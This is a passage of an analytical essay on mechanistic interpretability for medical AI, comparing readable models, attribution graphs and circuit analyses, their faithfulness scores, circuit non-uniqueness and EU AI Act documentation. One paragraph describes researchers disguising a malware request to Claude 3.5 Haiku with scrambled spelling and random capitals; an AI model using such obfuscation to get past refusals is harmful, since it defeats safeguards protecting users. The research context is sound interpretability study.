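The most practical objection is that a hospital could avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Mattioli and Pelillo draw on her argument that people can communicate such models to different audiences without creating a separate explanation afterwards. One example is a risk score that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for age. Lundberg and Lee observed that such a model is its own best explanation. Its list of contributions is also its mechanism, so nobody has to choose between a list and a circuit.

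Mattioli and Pelillo cite work in which readable models matched the best opaque ones and exposed hidden flaws in them. This work challenges the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention as a possible drawback. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a simple type of model can become hard to interpret when it is very large, or when its input features are strongly correlated, as blood pressure, weight and age often are.

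Ayonrinde and Jaburi also object to grouping circuits with other explanations made after training. They use "post-hoc" only for accounts that merely seem to match a model's behaviour, whereas circuit research tries to recover the steps the model actually took. That is a fair description of the aim, but Rudin's readable models keep their advantage because researchers can still get a circuit's steps wrong, while a readable model's steps don't need to be recovered.

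Rudin's advice seems hard to improve on for a model that predicts risk from a table of measurements, and a hospital should want evidence that an opaque model does much better than a readable one before it considers explaining the opaque one. But no readable model can answer doctors' ordinary-English questions on almost any medical topic as well as language models do.

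## How closely do circuit accounts match the model they describe?

Published measurements suggest that attribution graphs describe an internal feature's effects fairly accurately one or two layers later, but much less accurately many layers later. The graphs also leave out some of the computation, including how the model computes its attention patterns. Older circuits made of attention heads avoid some of these problems because they consist of the model's own parts, but their faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers test them.

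### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for sentences about Mary and John kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the score rose substantially. It fell when they replaced the ablated activity with activity from one other sentence rather than an average over many. It also depended on whether they kept each head only at the token positions Wang and colleagues had specified.

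The version of the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit ablates connections and distinguishes between token positions. The median score on this version was well over 100%, so the circuit's output typically favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

The measured match also depends on whether the scores are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4.0 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 0.5 points above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit too.

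The scores also varied widely between sentences, which the average doesn't show. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model gave the names almost equal probabilities, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. A doctor who needs an explanation for one patient therefore can't rely on a good average match.

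They also found a case where the choice of ablation determines which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so every step was known. At each character of its input, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing this information with activity from another input changes nothing, and the connection that carries it seems unnecessary. Replacing the information with zeros removes it, which makes the connection essential.

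This explains why ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automatic method, had seemed to do badly on such models. They ran it with activity from other inputs but compared the result with the circuit that is correct when zeros are used instead. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the matching circuit, ACDC and two other methods all recovered it perfectly.

The researcher's choice of ablation therefore partly determines what a circuit explains. The parts a model needs to output "visual disturbances" rather than "decreased appetite" may differ from the parts it needs to output any symptom at all. Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier papers had each used a different procedure. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has since given researchers a shared one, which makes methods easier to compare, but users still have to choose which question to ask. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in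 *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite work from the same year that finds circuits with provable guarantees in vision models.

### Testing the replacement model

Attribution graphs raise a different problem because they describe a replacement model rather than the original. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the graphs in March 2025, along with several measurements of how well the two models agree.

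In the best-known result, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The replacement used the largest transcoder built for an 18-layer research model, with 10 million internal features. The prompts were a random sample of ordinary text, limited to cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The confidence limit makes the test harder because it removes tokens that almost any model would get right. But the sample also excludes every case where the original model was wrong, which are the answers a doctor would most want explained.

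The 50% figure applies to the replacement model running by itself, where an error in one layer affects all the later ones. It does not mean that half of all attribution graphs are wrong, because the graphs use the local replacement model, whose output on the prompt always matches the original model's. To find out whether the local replacement model also works the same way as the original, researchers have to change something inside each and compare the effects.

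Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs against the original model in two ways. In one, they ablated every internal feature in the graph on 20 prompts, measured how much each later feature changed in the original model, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects by size perfectly and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to the real one. This is good evidence that the graphs capture many of the connections that matter. However, the comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graph correctly showed which features excite others and which suppress them.

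The other test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.8, scaling one set to match the other as closely as possible would still leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the other's squared size. The measured normalised squared error was close to this, at about 0.4.

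After that, the errors compounded. The directions of the effects diverged gradually, while their sizes could become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes go wrong because the local replacement model freezes a rescaling step that normally keeps activations from growing too large. They also froze attention in both models, so the test could not detect disagreements that arise when a change alters where the model attends.

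Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but they agreed with it slightly less about the effects of changes and made larger errors in the size of those effects. Someone who judged transcoders only by their outputs would therefore choose one that was, if anything, slightly less faithful to the model's mechanism.

The preeclampsia case involved Claude 3.5 Haiku, not the 18-layer model. Haiku's largest transcoder was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues' intervention, which changed Haiku's answer to "decreased appetite", is better evidence about that case than any of these averages.

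Such interventions often have to be very strong. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a group of features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so they push the features to negative values. In the acronym example, reversing the group that promotes "A" as the second letter had little effect, and the answer changed noticeably only when they set the group to −5 times its normal strength. They think their interventions capture only part of the mechanism, even when a group plays the role the graph gives it. They conclude that their circuits may describe the model's mechanisms accurately at a very coarse level but could be improved substantially.

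### Error nodes and the two graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from readable nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node.

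Suppose 80% of the input to "visual disturbances" comes from a preeclampsia feature and 20% from an error node. The preeclampsia feature in turn gets 70% of its input from the words of the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For the completeness score, the answer has a weight of 1 and the preeclampsia feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.76

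The replacement score is lower because it shrinks with every step in a chain. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", a graph made with ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement. With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

Cross-layer transcoders owe part of their advantage to shorter paths, which are not always more faithful to the model. In the ordinary transcoders' graph linking Copenhagen to Denmark, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph describes the mechanism less accurately, despite its better replacement score. Neither score would reveal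 this, because researchers calculate both from the graph alone.

The scores also apply to the full or pruned graph, not to the simplified diagrams in the papers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the diagrams because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Readers therefore have no figure for how much of the answer a diagram explains.

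Error nodes sometimes hide almost all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. They note that the prompt was very unlike the transcoder's training text. Hurried clinical notes, with their abbreviations and misspellings, might cause a milder version of the same problem.

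### Missing attention and inactive features

The graphs also fail when the important step is computing where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". One was the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph did not show how the model selected the answer.

Researchers investigating by hand found three features that seem to respond to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial role. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. Medical exams often consist of multiple-choice questions, so a graph of how a model passed one could easily leave out the medical knowledge involved.

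A simpler case shows that older methods sometimes do better. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not that "Sally" matters because it came after "Aunt", so it explains very little. Research on small models had already shown that certain attention heads, called induction heads, attend to the word that followed an earlier copy of the current word.

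Attention is difficult to add to a graph because it depends on pairs of features. How much one token attends to another depends on a score that compares the two. If *a*ᵢ are the strengths of the features on one token and *b*ⱼ those on the other, each head's score is roughly

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for each pair. With 200 active features on each token, one head would have 40,000 pairs to consider for those two tokens alone. Several heads may also share the work, in which case studying one of them could be misleading.

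Anthropic has since published a follow-up on this problem, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (cited in *CLT-Forge*, 2026). But researchers still publish graphs with frozen attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses them and notes that the direct effects it calculates are exact but exclude the features' effects on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) also treats attention as constant.

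Another approach is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 extra training that left most of its attention connections with no effect. The paper then identified the attention heads and pairs of tokens that carried the edges in ten attribution graphs for tasks such as naming the indirect object. The retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than the ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. This partly solves the problem, because a researcher can see the route by which information reached the answer. She would still have to work out why the heads attended to those tokens, and her explanation would apply to the retrained model, not the original.

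Besides freezing attention, the graphs leave out inactive features, even though a model's answer can depend on them being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why those features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

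Ameisen and colleagues found inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one of the two. This works when someone already suspects which features matter. If a patient's notes said that surgeons had removed her gallbladder, a model might correctly suppress its gallbladder features. The graph would show preeclampsia but not that the model had ruled out the main alternative. A doctor could add the gallbladder features to the graph, but only if she thought of them.

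### Does the explanation survive a change of wording?

A doctor may write "high blood pressure" or "hypertension" for the same condition. If the model treats the two terms the same way, an explanation should not change much between them. Ladner and Althoff tested how stable internal features are when the wording of a sentence changes. They used published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models with about 0.1 to 2.6 billion parameters.

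They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many meanings in each sentence, and made three kinds of paraphrase. The mildest replaced one word before the chosen word with a synonym. A stronger one replaced every content word before it, and for the strongest, a language model rewrote the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features on the chosen word in the original and in each paraphrase. The overlap is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. If the lists share 10 features, they contain 30 distinct features, so the overlap is 10 / 30, or 0.33.

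These are the overlaps averaged over each model's layers:

| Model | Auxiliary network | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
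| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means fewer than 5 did. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the overlap for the sparse autoencoder fell to 0.05 after a full rewrite, or about 2 features out of 20.

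These figures come from a worst-case search and don't measure the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on all the paraphrases and took the range from the lowest to the highest value of each activation. They then used an optimisation program to search these ranges for the combination of values that changed the list of features most. The combination it found may not match the activations of any real sentence.

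The same applies to the paper's most striking example, a request to "culture a sample" using laboratory equipment. The biology features dropped out of the top eight at a point in the region around the paraphrases, but the paper does not show that changing "someone" to "somebody" was enough to remove them. The table therefore shows what a determined attacker might achieve, and probably overstates the effect of ordinary rewording.

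Ladner and Althoff also caution that the model itself may react to the change. GPT-2's most likely next word changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model behaves differently, a faithful explanation should change too, so overlap alone can't distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable model. A bad explanation can also score well, since a transcoder that always returned the same 20 features would get a perfect 1.

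For this reason, they also measured the gap between each auxiliary network and the model it imitates. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest number δ such that

|MLP(*h*) − transcoder(*h*)| ≤ δ

for every point *h* in the box and every number in the output. No one can check infinitely many points one by one, so they use a verification program that pushes the whole box through both networks at once and calculates a range that must contain every possible difference. The true worst case can't be larger than this bound. An attack that searches for bad points gives a lower limit, because the worst case must be at least as bad as anything the attack finds.

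In GPT-2, both limits rose in the later layers, so cautious calculation alone does not explain the growing gap. Ladner and Althoff think the later layers are arguably too unfaithful under this test to interpret meaningfully. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than sparse autoencoders, which is unsurprising because a transcoder has to approximate a calculation rather than just reproduce its input.

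The guaranteed bound fell by about 90% when OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 was trained further with a penalty on the size of its possible errors over the whole box. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which should make the description easier to read, but the autoencoder became slightly less accurate on the original sentences.

The remaining gap was large. The typical guaranteed bound was around 50, although the paraphrases usually moved each number by less than 1 from the middle of the box. The verification program could guarantee a place on the list for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features. Ladner and Althoff reasonably attribute some of this to GPT-2's own instability.

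The guarantees apply to one layer at a time and do not yet cover the connections between features, so they do not certify any circuit. The method also has not been extended to cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for the preeclampsia graph.

### Graphs of an image generator

Researchers can also test attribution graphs on image generators, where anyone can see whether an intervention worked. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the text and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the activity of one internal feature at one step, not the whole image.

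The graphs were much more complete for text than for images. Readable features accounted for 84% of the input to a target feature in the text stream, compared with 46% in the image stream. For the image feature, another 30% came from error nodes and 12% came directly from the prompt and the noisy image, and the rest was lost in simplifying the graph. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 0.80 for the "telephone" prompt, which is a completeness score. But an explanation of a scan might well be less complete than one of a written note.

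Some predictions based on the graphs were accurate. In the graphs, text provides about 90% of the attribution at the first step and about 5% at the last, so Mazur and colleagues expected interventions on text features to work only early on. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, and doing so during the last two steps never removed it. People labelled these pictures without knowing which ones the researchers had altered.

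Mazur and colleagues also used a graph to correct a mistake the model usually makes, drawing a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The graph showed that features on the words "stop sign" excited a red feature, while features for the requested colour suppressed it. Across eight similar prompts, the unaltered model produced the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56%, and suppressing three more features chosen from the graph raised it to 82%.

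The three extra features can also be chosen without a graph, by picking those that tend to be active together with the red feature. This simpler method gave the requested colour 77% of the time, compared with 82% with the graph, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the features chosen with the graph destroyed the object in fewer pictures, 14% compared with 22%.

Mazur and colleagues used even more extreme interventions than Anthropic, setting the features to −80 times their normal strength. Such a large change can show that a feature can influence colour, but it is weak evidence of how much effect the feature has at its usual strength. Their graphs also freeze attention, so they have the same gap as the graphs for language models.

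### Models trained to be easier to trace

Researchers could avoid many of these errors by training a model whose own parts are readable. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described this approach in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. Most of the weights in their models are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and researchers can trace a circuit through the neurons themselves. They don't need a transcoder or error nodes, and they don't have to wonder whether an imitation works in the same way as the original. But anyone testing such a circuit still has to choose an ablation, so the problem that Miller and colleagues found remains.

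Ladner and Althoff cite this work when they say that tracing circuits in the actual model does not yet scale to the most capable language models. Researchers still rely on transcoders for those models. A weight-sparse model also can't explain an ordinary model that a hospital already uses, because the two models may reach the same answer by different steps.

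## Would a second analyst find the same circuit?

A second analyst would probably find a different circuit, judging by the circuits researchers have compared so far. One model can contain many circuits for the same task that all pass the usual tests, and fairly small choices affect which one a researcher finds. Researchers disagree about whether these circuits are separate mechanisms or different parts of one. Nearly all the evidence concerns circuits made of attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons, not attribution graphs like the one for preeclampsia.

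### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how the problem arises in a model with one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts each copy the input, and the output *Y* is 1 if either of them is 1:

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* or *B*

A researcher who suspects that *A* is the circuit sets *B* to 0 and finds that the output still equals *X*. Another researcher who suspects *B* sets *A* to 0 and gets the same result. The circuit containing both parts also matches the model perfectly, so a faithfulness score that only compares outputs can't distinguish the three circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which contains both parts, and leaves *A* and *B* tied. No general rule about simplicity can break the tie, because swapping *A* and *B* leaves the model unchanged.

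Researchers can settle the question by changing one part of the model at a time and comparing the result with what each circuit predicts. A circuit that leaves out a part predicts that changing that part has no effect.

| | Output for *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 | After setting *A* to 1 | After setting *B* to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
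| Circuit with *B* only | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts is right every time. If an engineer wanted the model to stop using *X* and relied on the circuit containing only *A*, she would disable *A* and find that the output hadn't changed.

We know which parts to change in this example, but in a large network the backup route may operate only for some inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

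### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to let them test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed.

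The researchers then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An interpretation counted as valid if each gate's output always matched its neuron's activity. The average circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, for a total across all the circuits of more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers copied activity from one run into another. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. So this more demanding intervention, which is enough to identify the right circuit in the two-route example, can still leave more than one explanation.

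The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which fit many tasks into the same weights.

The totals probably include many near-duplicates, because a circuit with an unnecessary connection still counts if it gives the right answers. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to a single explanation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, which alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

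### Different circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits scored the right name above the wrong one in every sentence, even with all other connections set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 90% accurate.

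Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, and the circuits still differed. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. This is a strict test, though, because a connection that each search had a 90% chance of finding would appear in all 20 circuits only 12% of the time. Older methods were also unstable. ACDC's circuits changed with the order in which the program visited the attention heads in a layer, and those from edge attribution patching changed when the researchers used different names in the sentences.

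Some of the variation depends on how closely a circuit has to match the model. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right name scores higher than the wrong one, which is a fairly loose test. They also used Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. When they optimized only for the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter standard would therefore make two analysts' circuits more similar, but they would still differ substantially.

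Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about groups of neurons. A demonstration from Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted the study. In it, removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz gave three smaller models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and selected 12 neurons for each question. Yavuz then replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the easier question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

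Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the model's preference, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was initially less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The study is a pilot with at most 11 questions per model, and it tested groups of neurons without tracing the connections between them.

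Even so, the result limits what we can infer from the preeclampsia experiment, because a second analyst might have found a different group of internal features that changes the answer in the same way.

The choice of ablation can also make analysts disagree about the same neurons. In a separate test with questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. When Yavuz instead gave those neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, the preference barely changed. An analyst who used zeros might conclude that the neurons held knowledge about Paris, while one who used the replacement values would find little sign of it.

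### What a regulator might receive

This is also a legal question in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system".

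Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that a circuit would be useful to a company for these purposes only if a second competent analyst, with the same model and software, would give a compatible explanation. To test whether that would happen, Mahale used GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to replace ablated activity with, which faithfulness measure to use and how to decide the circuit's size. Every option came from published software.

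Before the main run, Mahale registered the plan, which contained 18,480 combinations of choices. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file. The statement named the layers that contained most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and classed it as sparse, moderate or distributed.

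Mahale measured disagreement by the probability that two analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n*ᵢ is the number that lead to statement *i*, this is

1 − Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Two analyses picked at random from Mahale's 7,561 would give different statements 73.2% of the time. For comparison, if six of ten analysts said "early layers" and four said "late layers", the chance that two of them disagreed would be 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 53%. The most common statement in Mahale's analyses described a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the next most common described a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if a large majority of reasonable analyses support it, and even the loosest standard tested required 80%.

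Requiring everyone to use the same faithfulness measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but 59.4% of pairs still differed. Mahale also generated statements for people affected by a decision, mainly about the part of the input that mattered. The simplest version allowed only two statements, but 39.5% of pairs disagreed.

These figures probably exaggerate how much two careful analysts would disagree, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but a circuit of 10 connections that lay entirely inside one of 10,000 would have an overlap of 0.1%. About 18% of pairs combined those two sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers named in the statement, 27% of pairs still differed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The methods therefore find something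 real about the model, but two analysts would still place the behaviour in different layers more than a quarter of the time.

Mahale, the study's only author, examined one small model from 2019 on one task. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second model but had not done so when the paper came out. None of the passages Mahale quotes from the Act mentions circuits, and a company could probably describe the general logic of its system without one. The study gives regulators a reason to be wary of a company that submits a single circuit as evidence, even one with a high faithfulness score.

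### One mechanism or several?

Defenders of circuits can reply that two analysts may find different circuits that reflect the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used ACDC on five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" when "A B C" appeared again after "A B C D" and some unrelated words. They searched for separate circuits for four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and for a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times with new examples, which gave 75 circuits.

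In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped by 38.5% on average, barely more than the 36.6% for circuits for different groups. But these differences had little effect on the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one group's circuit and added them to the connections common to every group. The added connections improved performance on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

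They also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other to recall a memorised pair. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

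Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers. They believe a model contains many distinct mechanisms for one task, all active during normal operation. They argue theoretically that a large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different subsets will inevitably add up to almost the same output.

However, one of their own results fits poorly with separate mechanisms. When they removed the first of their two circuits from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance level, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. In the two-route example, removing *A* leaves *B* working normally. The 96 connections that the two circuits share may therefore matter more than their number suggests.

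Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this suspicion. They found a chain of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of them from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. A new search that excluded all three failed to find a good circuit for the task. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers grouped the sentences by the order of the names. The task as a whole therefore seems to have a common core, but not one that every sentence needs.

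Mahale rejects the single-mechanism view for a different reason. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. But a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name 51% of the time. Results from circuits that can barely do the task are weak evidence about whether good circuits share a mechanism. Kappa was also low for the largest circuits, but those made few errors to compare.

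Makou's evidence is stronger, but it mostly shows that one circuit can perform the same function as another, which would also be true of *A* and *B*. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out whether a model has redundant routes. Until someone does this, perhaps the most likely explanation is that the computation is spread over many connections with a partly shared core, and each search finds a different sample of those connections.

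How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. If a doctor wants to know whether the model used the concept of preeclampsia to reach its answer, it doesn't matter that two circuits carry the concept through different attention heads, but it is a serious problem if one circuit includes preeclampsia and the other goes directly from the symptoms to the answer. None of these studies tested whether attribution graphs can conflict in this way, and Makou and colleagues call it an open question whether circuits made of internal features vary as much as those made of whole components.

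### How importance methods compare

Importance methods also disagree with one another, as Krishna and colleagues found, but a single importance method is easier to standardise than circuit analysis. Two analysts who use integrated gradients with the same baseline and model will get practically the same scores. Circuit analysts have more choices to agree on, and in Mahale's study, fixing the most influential choice left most of the disagreement unresolved.

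This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that work in different ways can have the same scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this underspecification, meaning that there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. The main problem for circuits is overdetermination, in which several parts of the model can each produce the output on their own. More interventions can reduce overdetermination, as they did for *A* and *B*.

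Circuit researchers can also repeat the search and keep the connections found in most runs. This raised the accuracy of Makou's circuits by about five percentage points. If several circuits remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Mahale would require anyone who files a circuit to state what share of reasonable analyses agree with it.

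## What happens when the two kinds of explanation are tested against each other?

A direct test would produce both feature-importance scores and a circuit for one model on one task, then check which better predicts how the model responds to the same changes. Such tests seem to be rare. One likely reason is that, as Zhang and colleagues observe, researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of explanation separately.

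The tests closest to a direct comparison use hybrids of the two methods, such as SHAP scores for internal features or heatmaps corrected using internal features. In some, importance scores become more faithful when they include information about intermediate steps or internal activity. None shows that a complete circuit predicts a model's behaviour better than a good importance method does.

### The same technique in two places

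Hanna and colleagues pointed out that edge attribution patching uses essentially the same formula as gradient × input, an older method for scoring words. Gradient × input multiplies a word's distance from a baseline by the slope of the model's output. Edge attribution patching applies this formula to a connection inside the model, using the activity on the altered prompt as the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is the general pattern. They sort methods by technique, and most techniques turn up in both fields:

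| Technique | Applied to the input | Applied to internal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Change something and rerun the model | Occlusion, RISE | Activation patching, path patching, ACDC |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Plain gradients, gradient × input | Attribution patching, edge attribution patching |
| Fitting a weighted sum | LIME | COAR |

Occlusion covers part of an image with a grey square, and Neuron Shapley divides credit among neurons. COAR predicts the effect of removing several internal parts by adding up their individual scores. Like a SHAP chart, it gives each part only one number, so it can't show that two attention heads can each compensate for the other's removal.

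Zhang and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders don't fit their scheme, and their position paper has no experiments. They also don't claim that the two kinds of score are interchangeable. Importance scores might not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while scores for internal parts reveal neurons that encode a bias.

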